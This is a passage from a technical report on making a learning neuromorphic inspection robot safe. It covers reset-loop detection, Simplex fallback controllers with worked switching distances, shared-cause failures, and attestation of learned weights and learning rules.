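A reset helps only if it removes the cause of the problem. Suppose the robot saves a damaged set of weights that makes its software hang. It would reload those weights after each reset and hang again, nearly five times a second with a 0.2-second timeout. This would drain the battery and leave the robot stuck in the duct.

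The start-up code needs a way to detect the reset loop. *Watchdog Timer Register*, from a chip datasheet, describes a flag that shows whether the watchdog caused the last reset. Tock, an operating system for small devices, supports a microcontroller with scratch registers that keep their contents through a soft reset, so software could use one to count resets. After three watchdog resets within ten minutes, the start-up code might freeze learning and load the original tested weights. After five, it might keep the motors off or hand control to a fallback controller. A brown-out could erase the count, so the robot should also keep a copy in permanent memory.

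The microcontroller may restart without the neuromorphic chip, which may then keep its old weights and potentials and continue learning in the meantime. If both restart, learned weights in ordinary on-chip memory may be lost, but those in permanent or memristive memory survive, including any harmful ones. The start-up code should therefore reset the chip too and follow the rollback steps described earlier.

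Resetting one chip without the other can also open a lock. On one of Xu and colleagues' boards, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which would have removed the storage chip's write protection, so they had to add a second lock with a secret code. In the duct robot, software that could reset only the neuromorphic chip might reopen its learning lock without running the start-up code that closes it. The designer should wire the two resets together so that neither chip can restart alone.

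## Handing control to a verified fallback controller

Cutting power to the wheels stops the duct robot but strands it in the duct, and cutting power to a drone's motors makes it fall. Such machines need a fallback controller. The usual way to add one is the Simplex architecture, which lets an unverified controller run a machine only while a simpler, verified one could still keep it safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

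### The parts of a Simplex system

Engineers call the unverified controller the advanced controller. In the duct robot, it is the network on the neuromorphic chip. Many papers call the fallback controller the baseline controller. The decision module chooses between the two at regular intervals. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. The duct robot's fallback controller has to stop and retreat, but it doesn't have to inspect anything.

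The decision module has to act before the machine is beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The module therefore needs to know the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define R by two conditions. It contains no unsafe states, and a machine that starts in R stays in R as long as the fallback controller is driving. The switching rule is then

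switch to the fallback controller if f(s, a) is not in R

Here s is the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and a is the command the advanced controller proposes. The model f predicts the machine's state at the next decision if the machine carries out that command.

The advanced controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 jets that takes over from the pilot when it predicts a crash into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

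### How far from the wall to switch

Suppose a robot larger than the duct robot is driving toward a wall at 2 meters per second. It can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and its fallback controller simply brakes. From 2 m/s it needs 2²/(2 × 2), or 1 meter, to stop. But the decision module checks only once every T seconds, and the advanced controller might accelerate until the next check. The module must therefore switch if the distance to the wall is no more than

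d = v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, a the acceleration and b the braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.205 meters and reach 2.1 m/s before the next check. It then needs 1.10 meters to brake, so the module must switch at about 1.31 meters. With checks every 0.5 seconds, the robot can travel 1.125 meters and reach 2.5 m/s, which raises the switching distance to about 2.69 meters. In a room where a wall is always within 2.5 meters ahead, the slower module would never let the advanced controller drive at this speed.

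The formula assumes the worst possible command, so a module that checks the actual command can sometimes wait longer before switching to the fallback controller. For example, if the advanced controller's proposed command is to hold speed for the next 0.1 seconds, 1.20 meters is enough.

The duct robot is much slower. At its top speed of 0.2 m/s, it travels 0.4 centimeters in one 20-millisecond control cycle and needs 4 centimeters to brake. With the 3-centimeter gap from the previous section, its decision module should switch to the fallback controller at 7.4 centimeters. The network normally starts to brake at 15 centimeters, so the fallback controller would take over only if the network braked far too late.

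### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation holds only if the robot and its surroundings behave as the model predicts. The table shows how the 1.31 meters would have to change if one assumption at a time were wrong.

| Assumption | Example of an error | Switching distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model: the brakes give 2 m/s² | Worn brakes give 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m |
| Sensors: the measured distance is exact | The sensor reads 10 cm too far | 1.41 m |
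| Timing: the readings are current | The readings are 0.05 s old | 1.47 m |
| Disturbances: the floor is level | The floor slopes 5° down toward the wall | 2.30 m |

If a robot with the worn brakes still switched at 1.31 meters, it could hit the wall at about 1 m/s. Errors can also make each other worse. If all four occurred together, the robot would need 4.44 meters, much more than adding the separate increases would give, because the slope cancels over half of the worn brakes' deceleration.

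The guarantee also requires the robot to be in the recoverable region to begin with. If someone opens a door one meter in front of it, the robot may already be too close to stop.

A designer could add a large margin for all of this, but the fallback controller would then take over when nothing was wrong. For the F-16 system, engineers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the system acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. One pilot warned that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. Nobody is there to switch off an unattended robot's fallback controller, but the robot won't finish its inspection if it keeps retreating from harmless walls.

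### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stays off until a person turns it back on, which doesn't suit a robot that nobody can reach. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe state, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched system may switch back and forth between controllers at the edge of the recoverable region, which can wear out the motors.

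Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex automatically returns control to the advanced controller, a conventional neural network, and retrains it. They tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target while staying at least 20 centimeters from obstacles. The rover had a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braked at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, it needed at least 41 centimeters of clearance, including 1 centimeter for anything hidden between two sensors' lines of sight. Control returned to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 81 centimeters away. The extra 40 centimeters is the distance the rover can cover in five decision periods, so the fallback controller would not have to take over again immediately.

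While the fallback controller drove, the network kept proposing commands that the rover did not carry out. The software simulated what each command would have done and used the result for training, with a large penalty if the command would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested each version of the network on the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

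| Training updates during fallback | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network was making mistakes. After all the retraining, the network still proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of the 1,000 runs, so the rover still needed its fallback controller.

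### Checking each plan instead of verifying the fallback

A complicated machine may need a fallback controller that is itself too complicated to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this problem by checking the fallback controller's plans while the machine is running:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
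2. The fallback controller proposes a series of commands that starts with this one and ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole series. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the series is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last series that passed.

The machine provably stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module's checks are correct. Those checks depend on an accurate model of the machine.

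In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected their commands ten times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units to each other, just above the limit of 1.7. Another simulation used F-16 jets whose fallback controller relied on neural networks designed for pairs of aircraft. With three jets, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three jets and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

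The checks can take a lot of computing. Mehmood and colleagues' laptop simulated one jet about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a new decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 jets one after another, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of each jet's flight between decisions. The duct robot's task is much easier because it can stop in 0.4 seconds. Its stored plan therefore needs only about 20 braking commands.

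In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues keep the verified fallback controller but let the software expand the region from which it is known to recover. If the advanced controller tries to leave that region, the software checks whether the fallback controller could recover from the new state. If so, the software adds that state and some nearby states to the region. In tests with a simulated race car, the first region took about 20 minutes to compute on a desktop computer, and each extension took less than a second.

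Even a one-second proof is far too slow for a 20-millisecond control cycle. But the method can save the new states and check them later, so a computer at the duct entrance could enlarge the robot's region between trips. The method also covers requirements with a deadline, such as the race car having to leave the curb within two time units of driving onto it. A designer could require the duct robot to start back toward the entrance within a minute of a low-battery warning.

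### Tests with learning and spiking controllers

There seems to be no published test of Simplex with a spiking network as the advanced controller, on a neuromorphic chip or in simulation. In the work on spiking controllers described earlier, Gupta and colleagues verify fixed weights before deployment and don't include a switch to another controller.

The closest test that included learning used a conventional neural network. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a real four-legged robot that kept learning for 20 episodes after training in simulation. A verified controller took over when the network's actions were unsafe, and the network learned from that controller's actions. The robot stayed safe in the episodes the researchers selected for comparison. In the 20th episode, they turned off the verified controller to test whether the network had learned to act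 safely alone.

Spiking networks have flown real drones alongside conventional controllers that could serve as a fallback. *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control* (Stroobants, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a spiking network that ran on an ordinary microcontroller attached to a 35-gram drone. The network tracked the commanded angle with an average error of 3.03 degrees, compared with 2.67 for the drone's usual PID controller. Its commands passed through the drone's own processor on their way to the motors, so a decision module could have checked them there. The paper doesn't report any switching between the two controllers in flight.

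*Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger drone that flew using a spiking vision network with fixed weights on Loihi. A conventional autopilot turned the system's commands into motor speeds. As a failsafe, a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drone's position. Outside the laboratory, a drone would need another way to track its position.

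A simpler precaution is to use the network only for part of a flight. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a drone took off and landed under its normal controller and switched to a conventional neural network only in the air. The duct robot could similarly use its fallback controller near the entrance, where people might be working.

### What changes when the advanced controller keeps learning

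If the advanced controller's weights change, the decision module doesn't have to be verified again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that the safety guarantee can survive any change to the controller, even in the middle of a run. At each step, their decision module makes a list of permitted commands. The probability of an unsafe outcome is then at most

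α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t is the largest chance that the list at step t includes a command that isn't known to be safe, and η is the chance that the analysis behind the fallback controller doesn't hold. Neither depends on how the advanced controller chooses its commands.

The proof requires that the advanced controller can reach the motors only through the module, and that the module doesn't rely on information from that controller. The duct robot's module therefore can't use a distance estimated by the learning network, and ordinary software on the microcontroller must not be able to drive the motors directly.

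At 50 decisions per second, a one-in-a-million risk per decision can add up to a total risk of as much as 18% after an hour. Repeated attempts are also a problem for a module that applies a statistical test to each command separately. If each unsafe command has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. A fixed rule such as the 7.4-centimeter limit adds no random error of its own, so the remaining statistical risk comes from the sensor readings.

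The guarantee covers only the hazards that the module checks for. A module that checks only distances would not stop the network from learning to drive in circles until the battery ran out.

#### Whether to learn during fallback

Neural Simplex could train during fallback because its software simulated what the network's own commands would have done. A local learning rule on a chip has no such simulation. Suppose the duct robot's network outputs a command to speed up while the fallback controller is backing away from a wall. The sensors then show the robot getting farther from the wall, and a reward for this would strengthen the synapses that produced the command to speed up. The safest default is therefore to freeze the weights while the fallback controller is driving, and to clear the traces and tags before learning resumes.

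The designer could instead let the network copy the fallback controller, as the four-legged robot's network did. Phan and colleagues avoided this because a network that imitates a cautious controller may become just as cautious. Copying may suit emergency braking but would be a poor way to learn duct inspection.

#### What the network learns from takeovers

A good fallback controller can keep the network from learning about danger. If the controller always stops the duct robot in time, the bumper never sends its negative signal, and nothing weakens the connections that steered the robot toward the wall.

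Phan and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the fallback controller and trained the network on the replacement. When they tested these networks without the fallback controller, each one produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. In another version, the software kept the network's own command as a training example and attached a penalty. These networks produced no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs.

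A takeover in the duct robot should therefore trigger a negative third factor just before the weights freeze. A late penalty could have little effect because tags can fade within a few steps, as in Intel's delayed-reward rule.

The robot could also learn to provoke takeovers. If the network receives a reward when the fallback controller returns the robot to a charger, it may learn to drive at walls. Blocking positive signals during fallback prevents this. But if the penalty for a takeover is too strong, the network may learn to stand still. The simulated rover's timeouts rose from 35 to 50 as its unrecoverable commands fell from 100 to 43, so it may have become too cautious for a while.

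Someone could exploit the penalty by repeatedly putting a hand in front of the distance sensor. As with repeated watchdog resets, if the fallback controller takes over several times in a short period, the robot should restore its last tested weights and then stop learning until a technician has examined it.

#### When the network may take over again

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that returns control once the system is safe and stable. For the duct robot, this could mean at least 27 centimeters of clear path ahead, which is the 7 centimeters it needs to stop with a gap plus one second of travel at top speed. A robot stopped in front of a wall will never meet this condition unless its fallback controller can back up or turn. Phan and colleagues' rover stopped, turned to a random clear direction and drove on slowly enough to leave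 other actions possible. In a narrow duct, the robot would have to reverse instead.

Another way to decide when to return control to the network is to simulate it for several steps and check that it would not trigger another takeover. This is harder with a spiking network that learns, because the simulation would need the neurons' present membrane potentials as well as the network's weights, and any learning after the return would make the prediction out of date.

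The network's internal state can cause problems even if its weights are frozen. Ten neurons in Stroobants and colleagues' drone controller add up past errors without any leak, much as a PID controller does. If these neurons kept running while another controller flew the drone, they could build up a large correction for errors that the network had no way to fix. The drone might then lurch when the network took over again. Before returning control to the network, the designer should reset these neurons, then let the network run briefly without controlling the motors.

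### Safe modes for different machines

A safe mode has to stay safe for as long as the machine may need it. Mehmood and colleagues call a series of commands permanently safe if the machine remains safe when it repeats the last command forever. Standing still meets this test for many wheeled robots, but hovering doesn't for a drone, because its battery runs out. The table includes examples from the Mehmood, Hobbs and Phan groups, along with the duct robot and a pacemaker.

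| Machine | Possible safe mode | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duct robot | Stop, then reverse slowly to the entrance | It may roll on a slope or back into something |
| Car | Pull over and stop | It has to find a clear place at the side of the road |
| Drone with rotors | Land at the nearest emergency site | It needs enough battery and a working position estimate |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle until a person can intervene | It will run out of fuel |
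| Spacecraft | Move to a safe orbit | Small disturbances can push it off course |
| Insulin pump | Stop delivering insulin | It can't remove insulin already in the body |
| Pacemaker | Continue at a fixed, tested rate | That rate may not suit the patient's activity |

A safe mode can easily guard against one danger and miss another. Phan and colleagues simulated an insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained neural controller and a fallback controller that turned the pump off. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600, because the network had learned to avoid the errors that triggered it. Blood glucose was supposed to stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per liter, but the switching rule guarded only against levels below 4. If the pump stayed off for long, a real patient's glucose could rise above the upper limit. An implanted pump that works offline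 would probably need a second fallback mode, with its own limits, that delivers a low, fixed dose.

Designers should also specify what happens to learning in safe mode. The duct robot could freeze its weights as soon as the fallback controller takes over, save its recent sensor readings for a technician, and load older weights only after its wheels have stopped. A drone has to replace its weights in flight, so its fallback controller must not use them.

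### Failures that affect both controllers

A second copy of the same network is a poor fallback because both copies can make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) reports that in digital control systems for nuclear plants, the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to identical copies, and that the established defense is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Even controllers with different designs can fail together if they share a power supply, clock or sensor.

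**Power.** If the motors draw so much current that the supply voltage drops, the neuromorphic chip and the fallback controller may both reset. A separate regulator and a small energy store can keep the fallback controller running, although it also draws power on standby. If the controller uses 10 milliwatts, it needs 4 millijoules for the 0.4 seconds the duct robot takes to stop. A 500-microfarad capacitor supplies that much as it discharges from 5 to 3 volts. The motors need far more energy, so the robot should have brakes that springs close when the power fails. Brakes can't land a drone, so it needs enough reserve power to do so.

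**Clock.** In the example of the larger robot, a clock running at half speed would stretch the time between checks from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If the module still switched at 1.31 meters, the robot could hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A fast clock is also dangerous if the robot measures its speed by counting wheel pulses in a fixed time. If the clock ran 10% fast, 2 m/s would read as about 1.8 m/s, and the module would wait until the wall was 1.11 meters away, although the robot needs 1.28 meters. A second clock can reveal either error, and a watchdog timeout should trigger the switch if the decision module's own clock stops.

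*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat a planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera images. Suppose each of two distance sensors fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on about one trip in a million. If instead 5% of each sensor's failures come from dust that blocks both, both fail on about one trip in 20,000, roughly 50 times as often. Pairing an ultrasonic sensor with an optical one would help if dust affected them differently.

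Better software cannot make up for sensors that barely distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the permitted risk of a wrong approval, and β is the chance that the module blocks useful movement when it is safe. δ measures, from 0 to 1, how different the sensor readings are in the two situations. Suppose a clear plastic panel across the duct looks almost the same to the sensors as an open passage, with δ = 0.1. If the module may wrongly approve driving on in at most 5% of cases, it can let the robot through an open passage at most 15% of the time. To tell the two apart more reliably, the robot would need a different sensor or would have to creep forward until its bumper touched the panel.

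**Resets and motors.** The previous section recommended resetting the microcontroller and the neuromorphic chip together, so a fallback controller running on that microcontroller would stop during the reset. This is acceptable in the duct robot if the wheels stop by default, but a drone needs its fallback controller on a processor that keeps running. Both controllers depend on the same motor driver. If the driver jams at full speed, neither can slow the robot, so the decision module should be able to cut motor power through a separate switch.

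The fallback controller may also receive bad information. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. The F-16 system switches itself off if a part it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Switching off is reasonable when a pilot can take over. An unattended machine needs a last resort that doesn't use the failed part. For example, a duct robot with no working distance sensors should brake and stay where it is, even if someone has to go in and retrieve it.

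## Proving which weights and learning rules a device holds

Whoever retrieves the duct robot has to decide whether it can go back in, and that depends on the weights and learning rules it now holds. Compromised software could send a copy of an old, approved set instead of the current one, but it can't forge attestation evidence.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number, 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Engineers call the hash of a device's memory its measurement.

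De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, describe the basic exchange. With an inspector's laptop and the duct robot, it would go like this:

1. The laptop sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The robot combines the challenge, its memory and a secret device key into one short code.
3. The robot sends back the code.
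4. The laptop repeats the calculation with the approved memory contents and checks that the codes match.

Any computer with a copy of the approved memory could produce the right code if no key were needed. The challenge must also be fresh each time, or malware could record one good answer and send it again later.

In this version the laptop holds the same secret key as the robot, so anyone who stole the laptop could forge the robot's answers. A digital signature avoids this because the robot signs with a private key and the laptop needs only the matching public key. But public-key calculations are slow on a small processor.

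### VRASED: attestation on a very small microcontroller

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VRASED, a system that keeps its attestation program in permanent memory. A small circuit resets the microcontroller if any other program reads the attestation key or anything interrupts the attestation program. An interruption could give malware time to move into a part of memory that the program has already measured. The researchers verified the circuit with automated proof tools and used a hashing program that came with its own proof.

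VRASED, tested on an FPGA version of a Texas Instruments microcontroller, added 6.3% to the logic cells and needed 4.5 kilobytes of permanent memory and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Measuring 4 kilobytes of memory took 0.45 seconds at 8 megahertz. SANCUS, an earlier all-hardware design, is nearly three times as fast but adds 12 times as much logic.

VRASED's running time grows in proportion to the memory it measures, so ReckOn's 132,000 one-byte weights would take about 14.5 seconds to measure. The duct robot's 0.2-second watchdog would reset the microcontroller before it finished. If the hardware write-protects the weights, the start-up code could instead measure them once, before starting the watchdog, and keep the hash in a register that stays locked until the next reset. To answer an inspector, the robot would then only have to combine the stored hash with the new challenge.

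VRASED also measures only the microcontroller's own memory, whereas ReckOn's weights are on another chip. To read them, the attestation program would have to send commands through a serial port, but VRASED's circuit resets the microcontroller if the program writes anywhere except its own working memory and the space for the result. A designer would probably have to add an exception for the serial port and repeat the proofs.

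### DICE: a key that depends on the software

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is an industry standard for measured boot, in which each layer of start-up software measures the next one before running it. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a recovery system built on DICE. After a reset, code in permanent memory combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the first program, then blocks access to the original secret until the next reset. Each later layer receives a new secret,

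new secret = HMAC(old secret, hash of the next program)

where HMAC is a standard function for combining a key with data. The device derives its signing key from these secrets, so a changed program leads to a different key. The inspector's laptop can follow a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer and check the measurement in the last one, as *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) explains.

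The Lazarus prototype ran on an NXP microcontroller with DICE already in its permanent memory. The whole recovery system used about 93 kilobytes of flash memory (14% of the total) and 8 kilobytes of working memory (2.5%). *A Formally Verified Implementation of DICE Measured Boot* reports that a verified version of DICE had little or no effect on code size and start-up time compared with an existing unverified one.

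Google's *Open Profile for DICE* recommends that the measurements cover every property that matters for security, including configuration. On a learning device, however, the signing key should depend only on what is supposed to stay fixed, such as the program, learning rules and limits. If the duct robot included its learned weights in the measurements, its signing key would change each time it restarted after learning. With a key that stays the same, the robot can sign its current weights separately.

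The same profile describes sealing, which encrypts data so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it. If the duct robot sealed its saved weights, software with a different learning rule couldn't read them. Software installed by an approved update couldn't read them either, so a technician would have to transfer the weights during the update.

### What a device can do offline

With no inspector connected, the robot's start-up code can still compare the measurement with a value signed by the manufacturer and keep the motors off if the two differ. This check needs only a public key, so there is no secret to steal, but the start-up code must be unchangeable. Checking the signature also delays the start. Budak, Safieh and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Secure Boot Mechanism Leveraging DICE as a Use Case*, add faster secret-key cryptography to shorten this delay.

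The duct robot could also check each new weight file before installing it, as the small device described in *CASU* (2022) does with software updates. That device uses VRASED to compute a code for each update and installs the update only if the code matches the token that came with it.

For events between inspections, the robot can keep a tamper-evident log in which each entry eᵢ gets a hash that includes the previous one:

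hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash. Malware could still recalculate the whole chain or delete the latest entries, so the latest hash and a count of the entries should be kept in memory that only protected code can write to. That code must also create the entries itself, because a valid chain of false entries would pass the check.

When an inspector connects, the robot can answer a fresh challenge and hand over its log. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) distinguishes evidence that a device produces at start-up, on request or unprompted. Evidence from start-up doesn't cover later changes, so the inspector should ask for a new measurement, and do so before resetting the robot, since a reset could erase malware that was only in working memory.

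### What to measure in a frozen network

For frozen digital weights, the device can hash everything that determines how the network behaves and whether it can learn:

M = H(weights, learning rules, epoch, lock bits)

If the measurement M omitted the weights, someone could replace the whole network without changing M. If M omitted the learning rules, someone could reverse the signs in a spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) rule without changing M, and the damage would begin as soon as learning was switched on.

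The learning epoch matters because some terms in a rule run once per epoch. If a tag loses a fixed fraction of its value each time, making the epoch 20 times longer makes the tag last 20 times as long. A reward could then strengthen connections that were active much earlier. The lock bits show whether the weights can still change. If the hash left them out, a frozen chip and a chip about to learn would give the same hash whenever their weights and rules were identical.

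Thresholds, delays, connection labels and the signs of the weights belong in the hash too, if the chip stores them separately. The start-up code should set the locks before it measures anything, so that nothing can change between measurement and locking. Each item also needs a fixed position and length. Otherwise, two configurations that divide the same string of bits differently would have the same hash.

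Some settings may be impossible to measure. If software can't read a register back, as may be the case with ODIN's override, the start-up code could report only the value it wrote there.

### When the weights are supposed to change

In the full design of CLP-SNN, Hajizada and colleagues' object-recognition network, the winning neuron adjusts its weights after each example, so a hash of all the weights should change over a day of learning. The device therefore has to prove something other than that its weights match an approved file.

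The table compares four options for a network of this kind with 300 prototype neurons. Each neuron has 1,280 weights of 7 bits, which take up 1,120 bytes, and the network makes one update a second.

| What the device provides | Storage per day | What an inspector can check | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the learning rule and weight bounds | Almost none | Which rule and limits are in force | Which weights the device has learned |
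| Signed copy of all weights every hour | 8.1 MB | The weights at each hour | Changes made and undone within the hour |
| Hash chain of every update | 97 MB with the new weights, 2.8 MB with 32-byte hashes alone | The order of the updates and, in the full log, their contents | Whether the inputs justified an update |
| Logged inputs for replay | 111 MB if each of the 1,280 inputs takes one byte | Whether the updates follow from the inputs and the rule | Whether the inputs were true |

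Attesting only the rule and bounds is enough if every permitted set of weights is safe and only the learning circuit can write to the weight memory. The certified intervals described earlier could show that every permitted set is safe, although nobody has yet adapted that method to spiking networks. Without that guarantee, the inspector needs to see the weights.

Periodic snapshots are simple, and a technician can load them into a test network. Each signed snapshot should include a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can present an old snapshot as the latest one. But if malware changed the steering weights at 10:05 and restored them at 10:55, the snapshots from 10:00 and 11:00 would show nothing unusual.

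A hash chain of every update would catch this if the logging circuit monitored the weight memory directly. A full log would fill the 640 kilobytes of flash on the NXP microcontroller in less than ten minutes, so the robot would need a separate memory card. The card wouldn't need special protection against changes, because altered entries would no longer match the chain, but someone could still destroy the card.

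Storing only the hashes saves 97% of the space. But nobody can recover weights from a hash, so the inspector needs another way to obtain each update, such as a copy of the full log or replay.

#### Replaying what the device experienced

The inspector replays the learning by starting an identical network from the last approved weights and feeding it the recorded inputs and rewards. If the robot also logged a hash of each update, the first mismatch would show when its learning departed from the rule.

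The storage needed depends mostly on the sensors. Four distance sensors that each send one byte 50 times a second produce 17 MB a day, much less than CLP-SNN's image features. The hashes would add 2.8 MB a day at one update a second.

The copy must match the chip bit for bit. If the learning engine rounds results at random, as in Lava's model of Loihi, the log must also include the random number generator's starting value. Hajizada and colleagues have published code for a simulated version of their network, which could be a starting point. But a simulator that gives similar accuracy may still produce different weights. Exact replay isn't possible with noisy analog neurons like those in BrainScaleS-2.

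The nearest equivalent on small conventional devices is *DIALED* (2021), which attests both the steps a program took and the data it used. It adds about a fifth as much logic and a fiftieth as many registers as the earlier design that attested both with the least extra hardware.

The duct robot could use a much smaller log because only the 256 one-byte weights in its last layer change. Saving a copy every minute with a 64-byte signature would take 0.46 MB a day, or about 14 MB for a month in the ducts. The best choice is probably to combine this log with a start-up measurement of the frozen layers, learning rule and limits. Full replay would be worth the extra storage if investigators needed to work out why the robot had learned to hit a wall.

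### Analog weights

Read noise rules out an exact hash for analog weights. In *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, Park and Kim (2026) found that an average of 0.79% of the output bits from a fabricated 32-by-32 memristor array differed over 100 measurements. If the errors were independent, two readings of 128 bits would match exactly only 36% of the time, and two readings of 1,024 bits only 0.03%. A mismatched hash also doesn't show how large the difference was.

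The device could instead compare each reading with a reference value and allow some error, such as the 5% suggested earlier for the duct robot. An attacker could exploit this allowance by changing many weights slightly in the same direction. Suppose 20 synapses, each with a weight of 0.052, together add 1.04 to a neuron with a threshold of 1. Lowering every weight by 4% would pass the test, but the total would fall to 0.998 and the neuron would no longer fire.

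The test should therefore also set a tighter limit on the error in each neuron's total weight. If the errors in individual weights are independent and about 1% each, they partly cancel, and the total of 20 equal weights should vary by only about 0.2%. Drift shifts many weights in the same direction, so the test would have to correct for it first.

A behavioral fingerprint is the pattern of spikes that a network produces for a set of test inputs. It can show that the chip still responds like the approved network, but many sets of weights could produce the same fingerprint. The inspector should use new inputs each time, because malware could store the answers to old ones. Compromised software could also pass the inputs to a hidden copy of the approved network, so the inspector needs attestation of the software that runs the test.

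If the chip refreshes its analog weights from a digital copy, the device can hash that copy exactly. It would then use the tolerance test and the fingerprint to check that the analog array still matches the digital copy.

### Device keys from memristors

A designer can store the device key in permanent memory or derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. With a PUF, the device recreates the key when needed, so the key isn't stored while the power is off. Variation between memristors is a nuisance for computing, but it makes them good candidates for PUFs.

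Nili, Adam and colleagues (2016) tested a memristor prototype over 30 days while varying the supply voltage by up to 20%, and found that about 1.5% of the output bits were wrong (*Highly-Secure Physically Unclonable Cryptographic Primitives Using Nonlinear Conductance and Analog State Tuning*). *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* reports an error rate below 1% for a fabricated array of about 1,000 bits, even when the temperature and read voltage changed.

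Heat can raise the error rate. Zhong, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security*, list one integrated chip with an error rate of 0% under normal conditions and 4.5% at 100 °C. Some of the simulated designs they review reach 12%.

Even a small error rate is a problem because a key has to be exactly right. At 1.5% per bit, a 256-bit key would be read correctly only 2% of the time. Reading it five times and taking the majority for each bit would raise this to about 99% if the errors were independent. But the same weak cells may fail repeatedly, so voting could help less.

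*A Secure Back-up and Restore for Resource-Constrained IoT based on Nanotechnology* (2020) describes a method that reads the physical unclonable function (PUF) at least twice to find unreliable bits. If too few reliable bits remain, it reports that key generation failed. An offline robot needs a fallback for this failure, because without its key it couldn't sign its log or decrypt its saved weights.

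A device can also identify itself directly with the PUF's output, and the match doesn't always have to be perfect. In Park and Kim's hardware-based emulation, 98.66% of 10,000 authentication attempts succeeded without error correction.

### Schemes designed for neuromorphic chips

No one seems to have published a test of a complete attestation scheme on a fabricated neuromorphic chip. Sorrentino and colleagues suggest future research on using physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to authenticate neuromorphic devices and protect weights during loading.

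The closest design comes from NEUROPULS, a European project to develop a neuromorphic accelerator that computes with light. Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues (2023), in *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project*, set out the planned scheme:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and a timestamp.
2. An optical PUF in the accelerator turns the challenge into a response. The response and the timestamp determine a random order for reading the device's memory.
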